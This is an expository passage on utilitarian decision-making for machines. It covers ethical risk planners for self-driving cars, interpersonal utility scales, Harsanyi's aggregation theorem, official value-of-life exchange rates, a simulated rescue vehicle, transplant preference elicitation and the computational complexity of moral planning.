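The responsibility term has a more dangerous flaw. Geisslinger and colleagues say that using the weight w_B for both J_B and J_R ensures that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. However, their formula divides J_B, but not J_R, by the number of road users, n. Together, the two terms weight person i's risk by w_B(1/n − rᵢ), where rᵢ is that person's degree of responsibility. With four road users and a pedestrian whose responsibility is 0.5, the weight is −0.25w_B, so these terms reward the planner for increasing the pedestrian's risk. Dividing J_R by n as well would fix this.

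Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting the principles equally. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to the car were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under the ethical one. They say the harm from the simulated accidents largely confirms this pattern, except that road users outside the car, taken together, suffered about the same total harm under the ethical and selfish planners. There were few accidents, so this is weak evidence either way. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so they left the responsibility term out of the test.

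Later planners change how the car estimates risk or learns to respond to it. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) modifies Geisslinger and colleagues' model, using a neural network to predict where other road users will go. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a system called EthicAR by trial and error. In one test, a car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. A version without ethical constraints tries to overtake with a small gap as soon as it calculates that no collision will occur, while EthicAR stays behind the cyclist and keeps its measure of the maximum risk to others at 0.1.

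*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines whose estimate of risk a planner should use. Most planners calculate risk from the car's own perspective, but a pedestrian cannot see what the car is going to do and may face a different risk. Minimising the car's estimate can increase the risk from someone else's perspective. The planner in this study can switch between perspectives or minimise a collective risk. With the collective measure, the car drove more assertively when others considered it low-risk and more cautiously when they would find its movements hard to predict. Considering other people's risk in this way sometimes shortened the car's journey.

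None of these methods determines how much weight to give each principle. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example, and say that all road users should agree on the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. They plan to start by studying users' preferences. They note that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them whatever the harm to others, so a survey of buyers would produce weights that favour the people inside the car.

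## Writing down the utility function

The formulas so far assume that the utilities and losses are already known numbers. To supply those numbers, a designer has to decide whose interests count, what is good for those people, what scale to measure it on and how to add the results.

### Whose interests count

A utility function gives no weight to people whose well-being it leaves out. Suppose a care robot can call a nurse at night, and each call lowers her well-being by 1 unit. If the function includes only the patient's well-being, the robot calls whenever the patient would gain anything. If it adds the nurse's well-being to the patient's, the robot calls only when the patient would gain more than 1 unit.

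The list of people is harder to write when the machine's choices affect who will exist. A future with 30 people at a well-being of 3 each has a higher total than one with 10 people at 8 each (90 against 80), but a much lower average. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain small sets of conditions, even though each condition seems hard to deny. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, cite these results as a reason to treat classical utilitarian functions as a problem in high-stakes AI. They also object that such functions score only what happens to the people affected, although moral judgments also depend on the agent, the action and the person judging. Their own framework can include all four factors. A committed utilitarian will not want to add the other three, and the population problem will seldom arise for a rescue robot choosing among people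 who already exist.

### What is good for them

Suppose a resident with lung disease asks her care robot to fetch cigarettes. Smoking would give her pleasure and satisfy a preference but damage her health, so the robot's response depends on which of these its utility function measures. Pleasure is hard to observe, and two people who give the same score on a questionnaire may feel differently. Preferences are easier to find out, because the robot can ask her or watch what she chooses, but people sometimes want things because they are misinformed, or stop wanting what they have long gone without. Health is the easiest of the three to measure, and a robot that maximised it would never fetch the cigarettes.

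The economist Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. In *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, Naser (2025) points out that capabilities are hard to reduce to a single number and regards this as a safeguard against oversimplification. But a machine that has to rank its options still needs some way to trade one capability against another.

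Designers often use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that should rise and fall with well-being, and a poor proxy can direct help to the wrong people. Naser simulated 1,500 job applicants and gave women, non-binary people and some other groups a penalty in the hiring score. He then adjusted a model to favour the worst-off groups, following John Rawls, but identified those groups by how accurately the model predicted their results. The unadjusted model was right about 83.6 per cent of women, because rejecting them was nearly always the "correct" answer in the biased data. It was right about only 61.8 per cent of men, who had no penalty. Men therefore counted as the worst-off group, and the adjustment raised their hiring rate by 17.3 percentage points. Naser counts this as a success for Rawls's principle, even though low accuracy is not the same as disadvantage.

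### The scale problem

Even if everyone agrees on what to measure, one person's units may not match another's. Suppose a care robot can take two residents, Ida and Tom, either for a walk or to a concert.

| | Walk | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 6 | 2 |
| Tom | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** |
| Tom, with his scale doubled | 2 | 8 |
| **New total** | **8** | **10** |

The robot chooses the walk on the first scale and the concert on the second. Tom's preferences, including those between gambles, are the same on both scales, because doubling every utility doubles every expected utility. On the first scale, Ida prefers the walk by 4 and Tom prefers the concert by 3, so multiplying Tom's utilities by any number above 4/3 changes the robot's choice to the concert.

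One remedy is to rescale each person's ratings so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. The walk and the concert then tie with a total of 1 each. But adding an outing that nobody would choose can break the tie. If the robot could also take them swimming, which Ida would rate at 4 and Tom at −5, Tom's scale would run from −5 to 4. The walk would then score 0.67 for him, bringing its total to 1.67, while the concert's total would stay at 1.

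Multiplying the utilities instead of adding them avoids the problem with units. The concert wins by 8 to 6, and doubling Tom's scale only makes it 16 to 12. However, the product depends on where each scale starts. Adding 5 to both of Tom's numbers makes the walk win by 36 to 18, but would not change the choice if the utilities were added.

According to Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, a common unit would require something outside people's heads, such as a good or a service, that can be added to any situation and raises everyone's utility by exactly the amount added. Visiting time might meet this requirement. If Ida would give up 40 minutes of visits to have the walk and Tom would give up 30 to have the concert, the walk is worth 10 minutes more than the concert.

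However, more than one thing may qualify as the common unit. Suppose money also qualifies, and an hour of visits is worth £3 to Ida, who is poor, and £10 to Tom. Her preference for the walk is then worth £2 and his for the concert £5, so the concert ranks higher. Caradonna and Raines accept that different units generally lead to different rankings and that choosing between units takes further economic or moral judgment. They do not claim that comparable utilities reflect how happy people feel. But they show that, for people who obey expected utility theory and whose preferences are varied enough, every ranking based on a common unit comes from adding utilities, adding them after stretching them to a common range, multiplying them, or a simple combination of these.

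### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

The economist John Harsanyi offered the best-known argument for adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his aggregation theorem for a fixed population and a set of lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has three assumptions:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
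2. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that some set of positive weights aᵢ makes the overall ranking match

overall value = Σ aᵢ × (expected utility for person i)

This is a strong conclusion to draw from assumptions that barely involve addition. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies it to AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) The post argues that designers should give up any intuition that an AI's utility function should have a term for equality, because that intuition conflicts with the theorem.

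But, as Greaves notes, anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the third assumption. Suppose one coin toss will give two people either 10 units each or nothing each, while another will give 10 units to one of them and nothing to the other. Each person has a 50% chance of getting 10 units either way, so the third assumption implies that the two tosses are equally good overall. An egalitarian prefers the first because it never leaves one person better off than the other.

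The theorem also does not determine the weights. With equal weights on the original numbers, Ida and Tom go for a walk. With a double weight for Tom, they go to the concert, and with a weight of 1,000 for Ida, Tom's wishes almost never matter. All three rankings satisfy every assumption. A weight also means nothing until someone has fixed the scale, since doubling Tom's utilities and halving his weight changes nothing. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A welfarist version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, describe this as one of Sen's main objections to reading the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. They add that the weights may not even be unique. If two residents always want the same things, the ranking stays the same however a given weight is divided between them.

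Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established weighted utilitarianism at most. She is less impressed by Sen and John Weymark's objection that utilities derived from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being at all. In her view, "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so the disagreement is mostly about words. Her defence helps a designer interpret each person's utilities, but not compare them between people.

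Equal weights require a further condition. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives one recent proof, in which preferences about unavailable options cannot affect the result. If the pool were closed, for example, Ida's and Tom's views on swimming could not affect the choice between the walk and the concert.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. Rawls used a similar thought experiment to support a different rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. With the original numbers, Harsanyi's observer would choose the walk because its average value is 3.5, compared with 3 for the concert. Rawls's rule selects the concert because the worse-off resident gets 2 there and only 1 on the walk. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics have asked how anyone could know that all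 free and rational people would accept either rule. Both rules also assume that Ida's 2 can be compared with Tom's 1.

### Weights are exchange rates

Any two weights in a sum imply an exchange rate, even if the designer never considered it. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, and the machine will let one person die to prevent eleven injuries.

Whether the rate is reasonable depends on what counts as an injury. In guidance on valuing safety measures, the US Department of Transportation (2011) expressed six levels of injury as fractions of a death.

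| Injury | Fraction of a death | Injuries equal to one death |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 333 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 21 |
| Serious | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| Severe | 0.266 | 3.8 |
| Critical | 0.593 | 1.7 |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | 1 |

The ratio of ten to one is close to the official rate for serious injuries. If the program also applies it to minor injuries, the machine will accept one death to prevent eleven of them, although the department would count those eleven together as about 3 per cent as bad as a death.

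Some designers will feel that no number of minor injuries could outweigh a death. They can give deaths absolute priority, but the machine will then accept a million minor injuries to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a death.

Official figures also imply an exchange rate between lives and time. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024 and $14.2 million in 2025. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel time. Dividing the 2024 figure by the hourly value gives about 628,000 hours of travel per death prevented, or about 72 continuous years.

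### A rescue robot's function

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, give a complete utility function for a simulated rescue vehicle, which makes it possible to work out its exchange rates:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

A rescued victim adds 100 points, half at pick-up and half on delivery, while a death subtracts 100 and each unit of time subtracts 1. Rescuing someone who would otherwise die is therefore worth 200 units of time, and rescuing someone who would otherwise still be waiting is worth 100. Carrying two people also scores the same as having delivered one. If a unit of time were a minute, a life would be worth 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with the 72 years implied by the official figures. The two rates measure different things, since delaying a rescue vehicle may endanger other people and delaying a commuter usually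 does not. But the designer should know whether the time penalty represents that danger or only lost time, especially if the function already counts deaths separately.

In the simulation, a user tells the vehicle to rescue a particular victim, and it may come across other victims on the way. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare five designs. The amoral agent only carries out the assignment. The utilitarian agent detours to pick up someone nearby if the state after the pick-up has a higher utility than the present state. The deontic agent obeys a rule against entering hazardous areas, and the utilitarian-deontic agent combines the detours with the rule. The dutiful agent does the same, but it makes at most one detour per mission and refuses any detour that would make it too late for the assigned victim.

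They ran all five on 1,000 random scenarios. Each had a 20 × 20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle could carry two people and considered detours only to victims within five cells. Anyone it had not reached within 45 units of time was lost. In one condition, entering a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one. In the other it took no extra time but still broke the rule, with these results:

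| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 people per mission in this condition, against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. When hazards did cost time, driving round one was often quicker than driving through it, so the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6 per cent, below the deontic agent's 81.3 and the dutiful agent's 81.2 per cent. The utilitarian agent had the lowest success rate, and the dutiful agent rescued the most people.

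Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that these results show the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. But the main fault is in the test for making a detour, which compares the state after the pick-up with the current state, not with the state the vehicle would reach by carrying on. Unless a deadline passes during the detour itself, picking someone up adds 50 points minus the points deducted for getting there. The vehicle will therefore accept almost any short detour, even if the delay means it can't save the person it was sent to save.

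In their illustration, the user sends the vehicle to rescue John. The utilitarian agent turns aside for Sheila and loses John, while the dutiful agent rescues John and then Max. If everyone left behind dies, the utilitarian agent's mission scores 100 − 200 = −100 and the dutiful agent's scores 200 − 100 = 100, before deductions for time and hazards. An agent that applied the same function to whole missions would have chosen the dutiful agent's route without a rule about commitments. Such a rule would still make a difference, because without it a maximiser would abandon John whenever doing so saved two others.

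The table also shows that the hazard rule prevented rescues. With no time penalty, entering a hazardous cell had no bad effect in the simulation, yet the deontic agent failed to rescue 189 assigned victims whom the amoral agent saved. A real hazard might destroy the vehicle or injure the people in it, but then the function should include that danger at a realistic weight. Its weight of one point per unit of exposure makes 200 units equal to a life.

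### Where the weights come from

In both *Moral Rebel Agents* and Naser's hiring model, the designers chose the weights themselves. One version of Naser's model maximises 0.7 times the accuracy for the lowest-scoring group plus 0.3 times the average accuracy for all the worst-off groups. If there are five such groups, an extra percentage point for the lowest adds 0.76 points to the total and an extra point for any of the others adds 0.06, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. Naser does not defend this ratio, and few readers would notice it in the formula.

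Expert panels can do better than a lone programmer because they know what tends to happen. A transplant surgeon can say how a patient's age affects survival, but has no special authority on how many deaths on the waiting list would justify better survival after surgery. The United States now allocates lungs by a score that adds up weighted facts about each patient, and officials derive the weights by asking people to compare those facts. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes a related mistake, confusing means with ends. It proposes that people say what they want the whole system to achieve, and that a computer work out which patients to prioritise.

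Health economics already has measures for this. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a number for the person's state of health, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is instead a healthy year lost to illness or early death. FMCSA (2026), the US safety regulator for lorries and buses, combines QALYs with economic costs to put a price on crashes.

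The numbers for health states usually come from surveys in which people compare a longer life in poor health with a shorter one in good health. Many respondents have never had the condition and may misjudge life with it. Weighting years of life by these numbers can also disadvantage disabled people. If a machine can rescue only one of two people, a wheelchair user who would live ten more years at 0.6 or another person who would live seven more years at 1, it rescues the second, for 7 QALYs rather than 6, although the first would live longer.

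The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) cautions that a constant value does not fit much larger risks. For example, nobody would accept certain death for $14.2 million. The figure also goes out of date. It was $9.1 million for 2012, so a program that still used that number with 2025 prices for everything else would count a life at 64 per cent of the official value.

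Public surveys draw on a much wider group. The best known is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was much weaker in some regions.

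The survey has serious defects as a source of weights. Visitors chose to take part, and young men were heavily over-represented. The dilemmas specified exactly who would die, whereas a real car has only probabilities and can rarely tell a stranger's age or occupation. Respondents also tended to favour people of higher social status, a preference few people would want to build into a car. Visitors judged what the car should do by choosing between whole groups of characters, so turning their answers into utilities requires a statistical model, which adds its own assumptions.

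### Learning weights from comparisons

Instead of a single large survey, Zilberstein and colleagues use a program that shows a participant two possible results of a transplant policy at a time. The participant says which is better, and the program uses the answer to choose the next pair. The researchers assume that utility is a weighted sum of the policy's objectives.

A simplified case with two objectives shows how the answers narrow the range of possible weights. Let w be the weight on survival after surgery and 1 − w the weight on preventing deaths on the waiting list. If a participant prefers a policy scoring (0.8, 0.6) on these objectives to one scoring (0.6, 0.8), w must be above 0.5. If she then prefers (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), w must be below 0.67. She therefore gives survival after surgery between one and two times as much weight as preventing deaths on the waiting list.

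The full program first rules out impossible weights in this way, then switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to converge. Participants answered about 40 questions each. The present US policy for hearts achieves 66 per cent of the utility possible with hindsight, as measured by the utility function learned from their answers. A policy optimised for that function achieves 95 per cent.

The 95 per cent measures how well the computer pursued the function, not whether the function is right. A weighted sum also trades objectives off at a fixed rate, so it cannot represent the view that fairness between regions matters more as the gap between them widens. Zilberstein and colleagues restrict utility to weighted sums for a practical reason. They prove that if utility could take any form in which more of each objective is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best policy could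 grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They also tested language models that had read the participants' explanations, and none predicted the answers more accurately than the weighted sum.

Combining participants' weights brings back the scale problem. A person with weights of 1 and 1 has the same preferences as one with weights of 2 and 2, so the designer has to standardise the weights first. Zilberstein and colleagues use two methods, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The choice makes no difference for a single person, but it can matter for a group. Suppose one participant cares only about the first objective and another cares about both equally. Adding their weights gives a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of the first objective under the first method, and about 2.4 to 1 under the second.

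### Moving the moral choice

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the moral considerations for and against an option into one evaluation. Choice aggregation, their formal version of what they call social aggregation, combines several people's rankings into a collective choice. Uncertainty aggregation averages over the ways the facts might turn out, weighted by probability, and can also average over rival moral theories.

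Their example is a program that moderates social media and has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Removing it protects the dignity of a naked child but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it preserves the document and respects the picture's public-domain status, but fails to protect the child's dignity. If the program counts the points in favour of each option, keeping the picture wins by 2 to 1. If it judges each option by the consideration it treats as most decisive, it may find both bad. If any serious objection rules an option out, neither is permissible. Asking users to vote would be choice aggregation, while uncertainty about whether children will see the post requires the third kind of aggregation.

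Baum and Slavkovik propose minimal conditions for value aggregation, including that adding a morally neutral value must not change the result and that adding a positive value must improve it. These conditions exclude some familiar rules. Averaging fails because the average of 4 and 6 is 5, and adding a positive value of 1 lowers it to about 3.7. The worst-off rule, which considers only the lowest value, fails because adding 3 to 2 and 5 leaves the minimum at 2. A sum meets both conditions. A designer who accepts them must therefore reject average utilitarianism and Rawls's rule, at least when the values belong to different people.

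They mainly argue that projects that try to avoid moral theory by collecting people's preferences still make moral choices, only less visibly, because somebody has to decide who has a say, how to measure their views and which procedure to use. To illustrate all three decisions, suppose the five members of a panel say that one death is as bad as 5, 10, 10, 100 and 1,000 serious injuries respectively.

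- If the designer uses the median, the answer is 10. If she uses the mean, it is 225.
- If she leaves out the fifth member as unrepresentative, the mean falls to 31.
- If she asks the same people how bad an injury is as a fraction of a death, their answers are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The mean is 0.082, which makes a death as bad as about 12 injuries.

Some questions should perhaps not go to a panel. Baum and Slavkovik mention someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants a phone that blocks nude images. Averaging that person's view with everyone else's would override a choice that is arguably theirs to make.

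They conclude only that consulting people needs a moral justification of its own, not that designers should stop doing it. There is often a good justification, since people who disagree about ethics may still accept a fair procedure, especially if they agree on it before anyone knows which answer it will give.

### Starting from physics

Most utility functions begin with a list of people and their preferences. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) tries to derive both from a description of the physical world. He uses cellular automata, which are simple worlds of cells that change state at each time step according to fixed rules. These worlds have no labels showing which groups of cells are agents or what those agents want.

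His method treats a possible goal as a hypothesis about a physical structure. It asks how likely someone who wanted to maximise the utility function u would have been to choose that structure, and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(u given structure) = P(structure given u) × P(u) / P(structure)

The prior probability P(u) is higher for simpler goals. Suppose a thermostat either has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, with a prior of 0.1, or has no goal, with a prior of 0.9. If someone with that goal would choose a thermostat with probability 0.5, and someone with no goal would do so with probability 0.01, the probability that the thermostat has the goal is 0.05 ÷ 0.059, or about 0.85.

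The welfare of a structure is then the sum of the utilities that all possible goals assign to the whole history of the world, each multiplied by its probability. Total welfare adds this up over every structure at every time:

W = Σ over times Σ over structures Σ over u of P(u given structure) × u(history)

The formula needs no separate rule about who counts, because everything counts to the extent that it resembles something with a goal. A stone therefore counts too, though less than the thermostat. If the stone were equally likely to be chosen under either goal, the probability that its goal is 20 degrees would stay at 0.1, and nine stones would together outweigh the thermostat. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He also notes that u and 2u represent the same preferences although 2u has twice the influence on the sum, and he leaves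 this scale problem unsolved.

No computer can evaluate the formula as it stands. Solomonoff's prior, the standard way to define "simpler" goals, is provably incomputable. The sum covers every possible utility function, and it may grow without limit or have a value that depends on the order of addition. Calculating P(structure given u) requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which philosophers do not have. Applying the formula to the real world would require translating it into actual physics and completely describing every particle. The number of structures is also unmanageable, because any finite set of cells counts as a structure. The 20 × 20 grid in the rescue simulation has 400 cells and therefore about 10¹²⁰ sets of them at each time step.

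## Computing the best action under uncertainty

A machine has to choose actions using a utility function that scores outcomes, and an action often matters mainly for what it makes possible later. The rescue vehicle lost John because it did not account for where continuing would have led. A planner avoids that mistake by comparing whole policies, each of which specifies an action for every state the machine might reach.

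### Working backwards

Listing and scoring every policy is infeasible even for small problems. A model with 286 combinations of state and time, and two actions available in each, has 2²⁸⁶ policies, or about 10⁸⁶. A planner therefore starts at the last step, where it has to consider only immediate results. It finds the best action in each state and records that action's value. Then it moves back one step. Every action there leads to states it has already valued, so it can score the action without looking further ahead. It repeats this until it reaches the present.

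The rule for each step is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s, t) = max over a of Σ P(s′ given s and a) × [R(s, a, s′) + V(s′, t + 1)]

V(s, t) is the value of being in state s at time t, s′ is a possible next state, and R is the reward for getting there. A state is worth as much as the best action available in it. An action is worth the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, averaged over the states it might lead to. The planner's horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead, and V is zero after the last step.

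The method works because the total is a plain sum of the rewards at each step. It can fail for a machine that uses risk-weighted utility, because the weight it gives an outcome depends on how that outcome ranks among all the outcomes of the policy, including those in branches the machine never entered.

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, illustrate planning with a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and in each hour that he waits he has a 0.6 chance of dying. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both survive, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies, and a 0.1 chance that both die. Each death counts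 as −10. For a single hour, the expected utilities are

waiting: 0.6 × (−10) = −6

taking: 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

With two hours to go, the planner evaluates the second hour first. If Hal is still alive and without insulin then, taking the insulin has a higher expected utility than waiting, so that state is worth −5. In the first hour, waiting has an immediate expected utility of −6 and a 0.4 chance of leading to the state worth −5, for a total of −8. Taking the insulin in the first hour is worth −5, because the model treats it as determining what happens to both of them. The best policy is therefore to take the insulin immediately.

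| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wait both hours | −6 + 0.4 × (−6) | −8.4 |
| Wait, then take | −6 + 0.4 × (−5) | −8 |
| Take at once | −5 | −5 |

The planner never has to calculate the −8.4, since it has already rejected waiting in the second hour.

These numbers leave out most of what people would argue about, including that the insulin is Carla's, that she has not agreed, that Hal is blameless, and whether he means to pay her back. They also don't show who bears the risk. If Hal waits both hours, he has a 0.84 chance of dying and Carla is safe. If he takes the insulin at once, each of them has a 0.25 chance of dying. Someone who thinks it worse to endanger an uninvolved neighbour could give Carla's death extra weight, and waiting becomes the best policy once her death counts more than about 2.4 times as much as Hal's. Waiting also becomes the best policy if the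 theft itself carries a penalty of more than 3.4, about a third of the penalty for a death. Kolker and colleagues prefer a method that also considers foreseeable regret and a ban on stealing, and in this example it favours waiting. The model also gives Hal only two options, so neither method can select telephoning Carla or calling an ambulance.

### The Utilibot

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) is an early plan to put this kind of calculation into a household robot. The design uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. One network tracks the user's health from vital signs, medical history and symptoms. It can estimate, for instance, the chance of a stroke given high blood pressure and numbness. Another tracks dangers in the home, such as a wet kitchen floor or carbon monoxide. A third combines the two and adds the robot's possible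 actions and their utilities. The last component turns all this into a Markov decision process and solves it for the best policy.

The first version was meant to mop floors, make tea and clean worktops without causing accidents, and to respond to medical emergencies by calling for help, giving oxygen and aspirin, and sending the patient's vital signs ahead. Choosing well among even these few actions depends heavily on the model. Aspirin is dangerous if a stroke is caused by a bleed rather than a clot, and telling them apart requires a brain scan. A network with a single entry for "stroke" cannot represent this distinction, which matters most when deciding whether to give aspirin.

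The utilities run from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs, and Cloos suggests −800 for a fever of 104°F. If these are treated as ordinary expected utilities, a treatment that kills 89 per cent of patients and restores the rest to perfect health scores 0.11 × 1,000 − 0.89 × 1,000 = −780, so the robot would choose it over leaving the fever alone. A scale based on how far outcomes are from normal is therefore not necessarily suitable for weighing risks.

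The Utilibot was only a proposal, and the paper reports no working robot or test. Cloos sketched the architecture, drew on other people's robots for abilities such as moving about and handling objects, and suggested a trial with one user in a laboratory set up as a home. The first version was utilitarian only in a limited sense, because it would have maximised one person's physical health. The second version would have added pleasure and pain, and the third would have added a second person.

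### How hard the calculation is

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser objected that no machine can work out all the consequences of all its actions for everyone, for all time. Cloos replied by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. But the Utilibot's decision procedure was itself an expected-utility calculation, so the amount of calculation it requires still matters.

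Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) uses this standard to separate the easy parts of utilitarian choice from the hard ones. Picking the best single action is easy if the value of each is known, because doubling the number of actions only doubles the time. Choosing becomes hard when a machine can combine actions and the value of a combination differs from the sum of its actions' separate values, as when two medicines each help alone but are harmful together.

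| Actions available | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A machine that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to get through the last figure. These counts rest on three assumptions: the machine uses each action at most once, the world does not change while it calculates, and any combination of actions might have any value. The third assumption makes the problem hard. If the value of a combination were the sum of the values of its actions, the machine could take every action with a positive value and ignore the rest.

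Working backwards is fast relative to the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of facts used to describe them. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a household are enough to distinguish more than a billion states.

Even checking a plan that somebody else has produced can be hard. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, compare several ethical principles:

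- A utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class thought to be harder still than the well-known NP-complete problems. The plan passes only if no reachable state is better than the one it ends in.
- A check that the plan does no avoidable harm is co-NP-complete, which probably means exponential time in the worst case. The checker may have to ask what would have happened without each possible subset of the plan's actions.
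- A check that the plan contains no forbidden action is quick, because it takes one pass through the list.

The proof for utilitarianism starts with an arbitrary planning problem and adds one bonus for a trivial action and another for solving the problem. A plan that collects only the first bonus is permissible only if the problem has no solution, so checking whether a plan is permissible is at least as hard as deciding whether the problem has a solution.

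The proof assumes that the effect of every action is certain, that only the final state has value, and that the alternative plans can be any length. The problem is much easier for a robot limited to plans of at most five steps. Valuing only the final state also has a moral drawback, because a patient who suffers and recovers scores the same as one who never suffered, unless the modeller includes the past suffering in the description of the final state.

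The rule-based check takes little computation partly because someone has already marked each action as good or bad, and that work is not counted. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) ranks the theories differently, with hedonism the least complex and consequentialism and deontology in equivalent classes. Both results can be correct, because a complexity result applies to a precisely defined task and not to an ethical theory as such.

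Uncertainty makes the best action harder to compute. Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is intractable in general, and so is approximating them. The calculation is easy for networks with a simple structure, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before. If the machine cannot observe the whole state, as in any real home, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete for a limited number of steps. For an unlimited number it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

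Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where a child nobody is watching may be getting into trouble. A hospital robot deciding which of thirty patients to visit has the same problem, because the other patients' conditions can change while it is elsewhere. In the general form of this problem, it is intractable even to determine whether the best policy earns any reward, so no tractable method can guarantee an approximation. The task that seemed best suited to a utilitarian machine is therefore among the hardest to do perfectly. Guarantees are available for an easier version, in which the limit of one visit per round has to hold only on average.

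Stenseke reasonably concludes from the proofs that a perfect moral machine is impossible, but the proofs concern the worst case as problems grow and don't show that a particular problem is slow to solve. Kolker and colleagues expanded Hal's dilemma to 286 combinations of state and time, and a laptop solved it in under a tenth of a second. They expect their method to slow down exponentially on larger problems because it compares every possible course of events. In a later thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke advises taking the complexity results with some caution because machine learning works well in practice without a theory to explain it. People are subject to the same limits, so the results give no reason to prefer a human decision-maker.

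A designer who uses an approximation can no longer be sure that the machine's choice is close to the best one. Fast methods rely on simplifying conditions that may not hold. One method of approximating probabilities in a Bayesian network is tractable only if none of the network's conditional probabilities is close to zero. This condition rules out a network that includes a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a fatal reaction, even though that chance may be the most important thing in the model.

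### Effects too distant to estimate

Some consequences are impossible to estimate, however much computing power an agent has. The philosopher James Lenman used this problem to argue against consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Hitler. Ordinary acts can change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and so which people exist centuries later. If actual consequences determine whether an act is right, these effects could outweigh everything the agent could foresee.

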